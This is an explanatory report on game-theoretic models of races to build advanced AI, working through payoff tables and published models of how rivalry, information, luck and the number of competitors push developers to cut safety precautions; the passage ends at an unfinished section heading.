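# Game-theoretic models of AI races and how agreements change developers' incentives

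## What do these models describe, and what terms do they use?

Game-theoretic models of AI races are simple mathematical descriptions of a competition to build very powerful AI. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In these models, a developer can push ahead or spend time and money making its system safe. Whoever finishes first gets most of the gains, but if the finished system causes a disaster, everyone suffers, including the developers who were careful and lost.

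The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI that does most of the cognitive work humans do, and ASI would far exceed humans at all of that work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, includes both military and economic work in its definition of AGI.

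The people who run AI companies describe their position in similar terms. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time for security and safety work. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If he is right about the gaps, a company that slowed down alone for half a year could expect to lose its place.

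### One table, four games

The players in these models are the developers, which can be companies, research teams or states. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that both companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Modellers use much the same mathematics for both. Abraham and colleagues model two countries as the players and assume that firms follow their government's lead.

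Each player chooses a strategy, in the simplest case either racing or restraint, without knowing what the other has chosen. Each combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, which is a number for how good that player considers the outcome. Payoffs need not reflect money or self-interest. For example, a laboratory head who cares mainly about humanity and thinks rival laboratories are careless will assign a high payoff to winning.

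Since nobody knows in advance how a race will end, the payoffs are expected utilities: take the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose there are two developers. Winning safely is worth 10 to each of them, and seeing the rival win safely is worth −10. A catastrophe is worth −30, and the winner's AI causes one with probability 0.1. If both hold back, nobody builds anything and both get 0. (These numbers are illustrative and come from no published model.)

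- A developer that races alone is sure to win, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6.
- A developer that holds back while its rival races gets 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 30 = −12.
- If both race, each wins half the time. The safe wins and safe losses cancel out, which leaves 0.1 × (−30) = −3.

| | Developer 2 restrains | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 restrains** | 0, 0 | −12, 6 |
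| **Developer 1 races** | 6, −12 | −3, −3 |

The first number in each cell is Developer 1's payoff. Developer 1 does better by racing whether Developer 2 restrains itself (6 rather than 0) or races (−3 rather than −12). Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does. Developer 2 faces the same payoffs, so both race and get −3, although each would have got 0 if both had shown restraint.

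That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A developer that stopped while the other continued would lower its payoff from −3 to −12. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome, and both developers dislike this one.

A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues recount that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND in 1950 and that the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

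Other inputs to the same table give other games. The payoffs below are those of one developer, and the rival's are the mirror image.

| Game | Inputs | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | as above | 0 | 6 | −3 | −12 |
| Stag hunt | catastrophe probability 0.5 | 0 | −10 | −15 | −20 |
| Deadlock | a rival's safe win is worth 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | −3 |
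| Harmony | catastrophe probability 0.4 with one racer, 0.8 with two | 0 | −6 | −24 | −18 |

What defines each game is the order of the four payoffs:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** race alone > both restrain > both race > restrain alone.
- **Stag hunt:** both restrain > race alone > both race > restrain alone.
- **Deadlock:** race alone > both race > both restrain > restrain alone.
- **Harmony:** both restrain > race alone, and restrain alone > both race.

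In the stag hunt, the catastrophe has become so likely that a developer does better to show restraint if its rival does. But if its rival races, it still prefers to race (−15 against −20), so there are two Nash equilibria, one with both restrained and one with both racing. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. With the payoffs in the table, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the developer puts the chance of its rival's restraint above one third, and racing does if it puts the chance lower.

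Terms for this second structure vary. Abraham and colleagues call it a "coordination game". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of safety scenarios for testing how AI models choose, classes the adoption of safe practices as a "stag hunt" and uses "coordination" for standard-setting.

Deadlock arises in the table because losing to a safe rival no longer hurts a developer. Both developers race, and both prefer that to a mutual halt (1.5 against 0), so they face no dilemma and would refuse a pause. People outside the game may prefer a halt, since they would share in the catastrophe but might not share in the winnings.

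In Harmony, each developer prefers restraint whatever the other does, so no agreement is necessary. This is possible only if a second racer adds enough danger, perhaps because competition makes both cut corners. In the table, a second racer doubles the probability of disaster from 0.4 to 0.8. If the danger were the same however many developers raced, a developer whose rival was already racing might as well join in, since it would gain some chance of winning without making disaster more likely.

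A related game is chicken, which *GT-HarmBench* pairs with brinkmanship. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 when one developer races and 0.6 when both do, a developer's payoff is 6 for racing alone, 0 if both hold back, −12 for holding back alone and −18 if both race. Each developer therefore wants to race only if the other holds back.

A game's name depends only on the order of its payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the name. Authors disagree about which of these games the real AI race resembles.

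### How much the winner takes, and who wins

In a winner-takes-all race, the first developer to finish gets all or nearly all of the gains. Abraham and colleagues give the usual reasons for expecting something close to this: influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. In their own model, however, the country that comes second still receives a positive payoff, because it can adopt the AGI that the other has built. They also assume that somebody is certain to build AGI, so the incentive to race comes from the difference between the payoffs for first and second place. A technology that enriched everyone equally, whoever built it, would give countries little reason to race, even if it were very valuable.

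A modeller also has to decide how a developer's efforts affect its chance of winning. One option is to give each developer a score, such as its capability minus whatever it has given up for safety, and have the highest score win. Economists use the same rule in the all-pay auction, where every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Under this rule, any lead is enough to win, however small, so the players are uncertain about who will win only if they do not know one another's scores.

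The alternative is a contest function, a formula that turns effort, or a lead, into a probability. The best-known version bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. If developer 1 puts in effort y₁, developer 2 puts in y₂ and so on up to developer n, the chance that developer 1 wins is

y₁^r / (y₁^r + y₂^r + … + yₙ^r).

The exponent r sets how decisive an advantage is. If two developers put in efforts of 60 and 40, the first wins 60% of the time when r is 1, 69% when r is 2 and 88% when r is 5. As r grows without limit, the formula approaches the rule that the highest score wins. If all n developers put in the same effort, each wins with probability 1/n.

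Another common version, the logistic function, uses the size of the lead. With two developers, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−k × lead)), where k has the same role as r above.

The choice of method strongly affects how much a delay reduces a developer's chance of winning. Take a six-week delay of the kind that Amodei described, and suppose the rival continues at its old speed. If the highest score wins, a developer that is twelve weeks ahead still wins after the delay, but one that is five weeks ahead loses. Under the logistic function with k at 0.1 per week, the twelve-week leader's chance of winning drops from 77% to 65%, and that of a developer level with its rival drops from 50% to 35%. With k at 0.5, the leader's chance drops from 99.8% to 95%, and the level developer's from 50% to 5%. These are again illustrative calculations. No race to AGI has ever finished, so there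 is no record from which to estimate k, and any value is a guess.

Abraham and colleagues use a parameter x, rather than a function, for the chance that a slower country still finishes first when the other accelerates. They require only that x be between zero and one half.

### Notation

Notation varies between papers on AI races, so this report uses one set of letters. The right-hand column below gives the nearest equivalents in the RAND model.

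| Symbol | Meaning | RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| V | value of winning safely | A |
| L | value when a rival wins safely | B |
| D | size of the loss in a catastrophe, which counts as −D | none; a shared cost c does roughly the work of p × D |
| p | probability that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe | none; their p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round |
| n | number of competitors | always 2 |
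| s | safety level: the probability, chosen by a developer, that its AI causes no catastrophe | two settings, "baseline" and "accelerated" |

In the first table above, V = 10, L = −10, D = 30, p = 0.1 and n = 2. L can be positive, zero or negative, depending on how a developer feels about its rival's success.

The symbols p and s are two ways to describe the same danger. Some modellers fix p in advance and ask who would race at that level of risk. Others let each developer choose s, knowing that a higher level slows it down, and p is then 1 − s for whichever developer wins. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build. This is a good objection to treating p as a fact of nature, but it has much less force against models in which developers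 choose s. Even a fixed p is a usable simplification for a period too short for anyone to make the technology much safer.

The word "restraint" is more likely to mislead than the letters, because its meaning varies between models. In the tables above, it meant that nobody builds the technology, and both developers got 0. In the RAND model, a country on the baseline strategy still builds AGI but pays more attention to risk, and two such countries each expect (A + B)/2. A result about mutual caution in a continuing race therefore does not apply to a pause, in which the race stops.

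### What a model of this kind can show

A race model can show what follows from a set of assumptions. If two developers have the payoffs in the first table, and each picks what is best for itself, both will race. This result follows by arithmetic, regardless of how real developers behave, but it doesn't establish whether any actual developer values victory at 10 and catastrophe at −30.

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral. That is fair for the numbers, since readers can choose their own values for A, B, c and x, but the structure is less neutral. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both countries see the same benefits and risks. The shared cost c arises only if a country accelerates, and it then falls on both countries even if the careful one finishes first. A reader who thinks careful development is also dangerous can include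 that danger only by adjusting A and B. A reader who thinks the US and China judge the danger differently needs another model.

The exercise is useful for locating disagreements. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5, with V, L and D unchanged, turned the prisoner's dilemma above into a stag hunt. Two people who argue about whether developers could ever agree to stop may have the same view of the prize and the damage, and differ only about p.

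## Why would a developer in a winner-takes-all race cut safety?

The catastrophe probability p was fixed in the tables above. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each developer choose it. Skipping precautions speeds a developer up but makes its AI more dangerous. The developer faces that added danger only if it wins, because a losing developer never switches its AI on.

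Each of n teams has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest score, x − s, wins. As before, s is the probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If μ is 0.5, the least capable team possible can take no precautions and beat the most capable team possible when that rival takes every precaution (a score of 0 against −0.5). If μ is 10, the gaps in skill are usually too wide to overcome by skipping precautions.

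A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0 and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI. At e = 1 it considers a rival's success just as bad as a disaster. In the V, L and D notation, this is

e = (V − L) / (V + D).

The conversion is not in the paper. It comes from rescaling the payoffs so that V becomes 1 and −D becomes 0. The first table in the previous section had V = 10, L = −10 and D = 30, so e was 20/40, or 0.5. A company with nothing against its rivals still has high enmity, e, if second place would ruin it. A strong fear of catastrophe lowers e.

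### If no team knows anyone's capability

In the first case, the teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their staff and funding but not how hard AI would be to build.

Since the teams are in identical positions, we can look for an equilibrium in which all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. We can then consider what happens if one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

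1. The cut changes the result only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε. That happens with probability ε/μ, whatever the number of teams, so the chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning gives the team an expected payoff of s, and losing gives it (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/μ.
3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway. In that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, for no benefit. The expected loss is ε/n.
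4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives **s = μ/(en)**. If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is one half.

The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5 because the gain in the second step is proportional to s. If both start from total safety, a cut of ε brings a gain of ε and a loss of ε/2, so both cut. As safety falls, the gain shrinks because winning with a more dangerous AI is worth less. At 0.5 the gain is ε/2, equal to the loss, so neither team cuts further.

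Neither team has improved its odds of winning by then. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which examines commitments by AI firms to share extreme profits, restates the model in terms of expected payoffs, calculated by multiplying the expected safety level by 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)/n. In the example, that gives each team 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both had kept to total safety, each would still have won half the time and had an expected payoff of 0.5.

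### If each team knows only its own capability

Now each team can choose its safety level based on its capability, so s becomes a function s(x). We assume more capable teams end up with higher scores, because otherwise a team could do better by destroying some of its own capability. A team with capability x then wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

A cut of ε lifts the team's score to that of a slightly more capable team. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the slope of s(x), so the team now beats every rival with a capability up to x + ε/(1 − s′(x)). Its chance of winning goes up by

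ε × (n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [μⁿ⁻¹(1 − s′(x))].

Each extra win is worth e × s(x), since the rival that the team overtakes has almost the same capability and therefore almost the same safety level. The loss is ε times the chance of winning anyway, (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain and loss equal and cancelling what they have in common leaves

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

The function s(x) = ax solves this if e(n − 1)a = 1 − a, so **s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)**, again capped at 1.

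With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the formula becomes s(x) = x/2. The strongest team chooses a safety level of 0.5, a middling one 0.25 and the weakest 0. A weak team is reckless because its recklessness can cause a disaster only if it wins, which it seldom does. Strong teams don't make up for this. Since e is at most 1, en − e + 1 is never smaller than en, so even the strongest team takes no more care than it would if it didn't know its own capability. The probability of disaster rises from one half when teams don't know their own capabilities to two thirds when they do.

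### If all capabilities are public

In the final case, every team can see every other team's capability. If the top team leads the second by Δ in capability and chooses safety level s, the second team would have to lower its safety to s − Δ to match the top team's score.

If the second-placed team cuts its safety from s to s − Δ and wins, its expected payoff is s − Δ. If it lets the top team win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It gains by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or es > Δ. The top team can raise its safety to **s = Δ/e** without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Teams further back would have to cut safety even more, so they don't affect this limit.

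If e = 0.5 and the top team leads by 0.2, the top team chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team would have to drop to 0.2 to draw level, and an AI that works one time in five is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the top team win is worth the same (0.5 × 0.4), so the second team has no reason to undercut it. If the top team had chosen 0.6, the second team could have drawn level at 0.4, which it would prefer to the 0.3 it would get by letting the top team win.

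A larger lead therefore lets the leading team take more precautions, and a lead of at least e allows total safety. If two teams are exactly level, both drop every precaution and a disaster is certain.

The overall probability of disaster is its average over all the capabilities teams might have. In the table, K stands for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
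| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | x/K | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)K] if μ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| All capabilities | Δ/e (top team) | 1 − μ/[(n + 1)e] if μ < e; otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[(n + 1)eμⁿ] |

### What raises the danger

For two teams, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster. (The paper plots the curves, and these particular values are calculated from its formulas.)

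| e | μ | Teams know nothing | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

A higher μ always lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change μ much, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks adds little speed. Lower enmity between teams also reduces the risk, and people have more influence over enmity than over μ. The paper lists building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims as ways to reduce it. Adding more teams usually raises the risk, as discussed in the next section.

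The finding that attracted most attention is that teams are always safest when they know nothing about each other or themselves. According to the paper's abstract, the danger also grows the more they know. The table only partly supports this. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The body of the paper acknowledges this exception when μ and e are both low. With two teams, maximal enmity and μ at most 1, the private and public formulas give identical results.

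Openness looks dangerous when μ is high. If each team knows only its own capability, a team takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With two teams, the chance of that falls as 1/μ². If capabilities are public, the winner takes risks when the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ. So at μ = 3 the public case is about twice as dangerous as the private one.

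The *AI & Society* version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) added a condition to the abstract. The results would point the way to safer development if they persisted "in more realistic models and analysis". The result about information has not held up well.

### If luck also decides the race

In the 2013 model, the developer with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no role. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced this rule with the logistic function from the previous section in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*). Their players are two states, and they call the function's steepness, m, "decisiveness".

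Suppose two states have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% if m is 1, to 65% if m is 6, and to 100% if m is infinite, as it is in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search a wide space of ideas, and high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. If so, m would be high in a race to scale up known methods and low in a race that depended on an unpredictable breakthrough.

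When luck matters more, cutting safety does less to help a state win, so states take more care. The article proves that risk rises with m, the decisiveness of the race, if states know nothing about anyone's capability or know only their own, except where the risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, it proves only that a perfectly decisive race is more dangerous than one decided almost wholly by luck, though in simulations the risk rises steeply between these extremes.

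Luck also affects whether openness is safer. With μ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones if m is above about 6, and safer if it is below. States that see each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they are nearly level. In a decisive race, near-ties cause most of the danger because a slight lead in speed wins everything. When luck plays a bigger part, a slight lead is worth little and both states restore their precautions. States that can't see each other's capabilities respond more slowly to the increase in luck, because a weak state still suspects that it is weak and still gambles. Below the switching point, publishing capabilities improves welfare in the article's sense by making a disaster less likely.

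Even at the extreme, the case for secrecy is thin for these parameters. The 2013 formulas describe exactly the limit of infinite m, and for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9 they give a risk of 49.5% under both private and public information. The gap opens up at a higher μ. With μ at 3, the same formulas give 13% for private information and 27% for public. (The article also prints a formula for the point above which public information becomes the more dangerous, with a cube in it where the 2013 formulas give a square. This looks like a misprint.)

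The paper illustrates its results with the missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders boasted of their missile production and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4. The paper argues that credible information might have prevented this. But the danger came from the size of the arsenals, and nobody claims that either side built its missiles carelessly because it was behind. The case therefore supports the idea that a country speeds up when it thinks it is losing, but it is weaker evidence about how the country treats safety.

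Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American project was becoming secretive, expensive and less cautious. This fits the theory, but the United States had also gone to war in the meantime, which would explain much of the change even if m had no effect.

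Nobody knows how decisive the race to AGI is, so it would be rash to recommend either secrecy or openness based on these models. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which is one of their remedies for enmity.

### If the loser's AI is dangerous too

The 2013 model assumes that a careless loser does no harm, but real developers, including those who finish second, test and release powerful systems throughout a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues account for harm from the loser by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety level, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ, where γ is between 0.5 and 1.

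The effect is easiest to see if neither state knows any capabilities and luck plays no part. A small cut ε raises the chance of winning by ε/μ, as before. If the state wins, the probability of success is now lower by γε. If it loses, the probability is lower by (1 − γ)ε, but the state values that success at only 1 − e. Balancing the gain against the loss gives

s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (2e).

When e and μ are both 1, s is 0.5 if only the winner counts and 0.25 if both developers count equally, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

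This is a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because others bear part of the consequences. (The journal article calls this a "public-good effect".) A state now gets part of the benefit of its precautions only if its rival wins, an outcome it cares less about. If states know at least their own capabilities, there is a second effect. Losers tend to be the less capable states, which were already taking fewer precautions, and their recklessness now adds to the risk.

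The weights always add up to one, so the formula divides a fixed amount of responsibility between two states and leaves out the possibility that a second dangerous AI adds to the danger from the first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes that possibility. In its model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. The laboratories choose their speed by deciding how much computing power to devote to capability research, while their safety effort stays fixed. Each has reason to go too fast because speed improves its odds of commercial leadership and the laboratory bears only a share of the extra hazard.

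To estimate how much each reason contributes, Gan compares the probability of catastrophe when three laboratories race with the probability when three laboratories follow a common rule on research speed. The contest for leadership accounts for about 65% of the difference if full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and about 44% if it carries a 25% chance. These percentages are averages, since the split depends on which motive he removes first. They are illustrative rather than measured, because Gan takes the 75% chance from another group's worked example and sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the laboratories race as fast as he assumed.

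Gan also finds that both motives would disappear if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard that its research added. This doesn't contradict the 2013 result, because teams in that model can see how capable their rivals are but can't use what the rivals have learned. He points out that real releases fall well short of his ideal, because they come late and laboratories keep some research to themselves.

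### If disaster is much worse than losing

The most alarming figures in the table above assume e = 1, which means that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues don't model teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Even e = 1 seems implausibly high for a disaster that could kill everyone, including the team. Later models, covered in the discussion of frontrunners and laggards, give catastrophe a separate payoff.

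The conversion formula gives the effect of a greater fear of disaster. These calculations again use the 2013 formulas, with V kept at 10, L kept at −10, and two teams with μ at 0.5.

| Loss in a disaster (D) | e | Teams know nothing | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 190 | 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

As D grows, the danger disappears if capabilities are public or wholly unknown, but barely changes if each team knows only its own. A team with almost no enmity would be happy for a stronger, more careful team to win. But it would not want to lose to a weaker team, because weaker teams are more careless, so it cuts its own safety to stay ahead of them. Developers can end up in a dangerous race even if none of them wants to beat the others for its own sake, so long as each doesn't trust those behind it to be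 careful.

That 70% depends on the no-luck rule, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, in a race with some luck, states with private information move to total safety as enmity disappears. When states differ in how much they mind a disaster, expected safety rises or stays the same as their average aversion to disaster increases. If democracies are more averse to disasters than autocracies, as the paper assumes, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

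### If developers can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once and keep it until somebody wins, but a real developer can change course. Its leaders may become more careful if their own next system looks dangerous, or less careful if a rival's release surprises them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports both kinds of response in a laboratory game. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, as one would expect from the 2013 model, but they also reacted to what their opponent had done in the previous round.

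Delay can be valuable in itself when competitors move several times. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that may deploy a technology before they learn to minimise its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off deploying unless it catches up with the leader.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium. The firms have no contract, so a firm that holds back relies on being able to speed up again if the other breaks away.

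A firm can react to its rival's progress only if it can see it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival can observe it, which resembles the gap between the models that companies use internally and those they release. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break away and makes restraint harder to sustain.

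That result is nearly the opposite of the 2013 finding because teams use the information differently. In the 2013 model, where each team moves only once, knowing a rival's capability helps a team work out how far it must cut its own safety. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model of firms deciding when to stop, makes the same point about the 2013 paper. In the 2026 model, observing a rival matters because a firm may want to stop only if the other stops too, a situation that cannot arise when everyone moves once.

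## How does the number of competitors change each one's chance of winning and the danger?

If n identical developers race, each has a 1/n chance of winning, which is 50% with two developers, 20% with five and 10% with ten. A developer gives up that chance if everyone agrees to stop, so the number of competitors also affects how much a pause is worth to each developer.

Differences in strength change these figures. Suppose one of n developers is twice as strong as each of its rivals, and the Tullock formula gives each one's chance of winning. If the exponent r is 1, the stronger developer's chance is 2/(n + 1). If r is 3, its strength counts as 2³ = 8 against 1 for each rival, so its chance is 8/(n + 7).

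| Developers | All identical | Stronger one, r = 1 | Stronger one, r = 3 | Each weaker one, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 89% | 11% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 67% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 47% | 6% |

With r at 3, going from two developers to ten costs the stronger one 42 percentage points and a weaker one only 5.

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, where luck plays no part, only a team near the maximum capability has much chance of winning against many rivals. A team at 80% of the maximum wins 80% of the time against one rival, 41% against four and 13% against nine. For a team at 50% of the maximum, the figures are 50%, 6% and 0.2%.

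### Why a developer that expects to lose takes more risks

A developer deciding whether to cut safety cares more about how much the cut would raise its chance of winning than about the chance itself. The two can change differently as the number of competitors grows.

Suppose a developer in a Tullock contest with r at 1 becomes 10% stronger than rivals that were its equals. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4% if it has one rival, but only from 10% to 10.9% if it has nine. In the 2013 model with no information about capabilities, the gain doesn't depend on the number of teams. A team's capability in that model is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, so the team is equally likely to fall just short of its best rival however strong that rival is.

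In that model, more competitors reduce a team's expected loss from cutting safety, because the team bears that loss only if it wins. With μ and e at 1, two teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where a further small cut ε would bring each of them an expected gain and an expected loss of 0.5ε. With five teams at that level, the gain is the same but the loss is only 0.2ε, so they keep cutting until their safety level is 0.2. One of the five AIs is certain to run at that lower safety level, although any given team's AI probably won't.

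### Risk and the number of teams in the 2013 model

When enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) are both 1, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − 1/n if teams know nothing about capabilities. It is 1 − 1/(n + 1) if they know their own capability or everyone's. The last two columns below use less enmity (e = 0.5) and make skill much more important (μ = 5). The percentages are calculated from the paper's formulas and don't appear in the paper itself.

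| Teams | No information, μ = 1, e = 1 | Private or public, μ = 1, e = 1 | Private, μ = 5, e = 0.5 | Public, μ = 5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 1.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 8 | 88% | 89% | 4.8% | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 17% | 38% |

Danger rises with the number of teams in every column except the private one at μ = 5, where five teams are less than half as dangerous as two. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this exception to a weak, reckless team being less likely to win against many rivals.

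That is only part of the explanation, because a larger field also leads moderately strong teams to cut safety. A team plays completely safe only if its capability is above 1.5 out of 5 when there are two teams, or above 3 when there are five. As a result, the chance that the winner has cut safety hardly falls, from 9% with two teams to 7.8% with five. The amount of safety such a winner has given up falls more. In a five-team race its capability is usually close to the threshold, and its AI fails on average one time in six, compared with one time in three in a two-team race. The overall chance that the winner's AI fails is therefore 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

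The threshold keeps rising as teams join. At ten teams it passes 5, so no team plays completely safe, and the danger is far higher than with two. The reversal therefore supports having four or five teams instead of two, but not an unlimited number, when skill mostly decides the race and rivals can't see one another's capabilities.

For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to make sure the separated teams forgot each other's capabilities.

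### If the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives another reason why a larger field can be safer. In his model, every developer ends up with an AI that it uses to compete, and chooses how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger, but any AI whose restrictions are looser than an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the least restricted AI, whoever owns it. If there is no catastrophe, each developer's chance of winning is given by the Tullock formula.

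The payoff is −1 for a catastrophe, 0 for losing safely and π for winning. In the V, L and D notation, π is (V − L)/(L + D).

A developer that is stricter about safety than its rivals lowers its own chance of winning and makes nobody safer, so in equilibrium all developers are equally strict. The developer that values winning most determines how strict they can all be, because it is the first to be tempted to be less strict than the others.

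If that developer goes further, it faces the extra danger whether it wins or loses. In a catastrophe it loses 1 + π/n, which hardly depends on the number of rivals. (With π at 0.1, the loss is 1.05 with two developers and 1.01 with ten.) As Polborn writes, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". But the gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.09 with ten. The danger is therefore greatest with two developers, as long as π is no more than 1. If the prize is larger than that, a third developer can increase the danger. The values in the first table in this reference (V = 10, L = −10 and D = 30) give π = 1.

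The paper works through an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. For π = 0.1, these are the lowest risks of catastrophe that developers can sustain:

| Developers | r = 3 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

The r = 30 column shows that a decisive contest can be dangerous even when every competitor fears catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win.

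These figures use the paper's full equilibrium condition, under which no developer can gain by loosening its restrictions by any amount. The paper's shortcut formula tests only small changes. For ten developers at r = 30, it gives a risk of 21% instead of 34%, but that outcome isn't stable, because a developer that loosened its restrictions by a tenth could raise its chance of winning, if everyone survives, from 10% to 66%, while the danger rose only from 21% to 23%. Under the full condition, extra competitors still reduce the danger, as Polborn found, but by much less than under the shortcut formula.

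Two assumptions matter more. First, Polborn follows an earlier argument in assuming that players will settle on the safest equilibrium available, but dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium too, since no developer can reduce the danger alone. Second, he assumes that all the AIs share one unknown threshold, so ten equally restricted AIs are no more dangerous than one. If each AI could instead fail independently, and developers kept to the levels in the r = 3 column, the total risk would be 13% with two developers, 21% with five and 29% with ten.

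### If safety and speed compete for the same money

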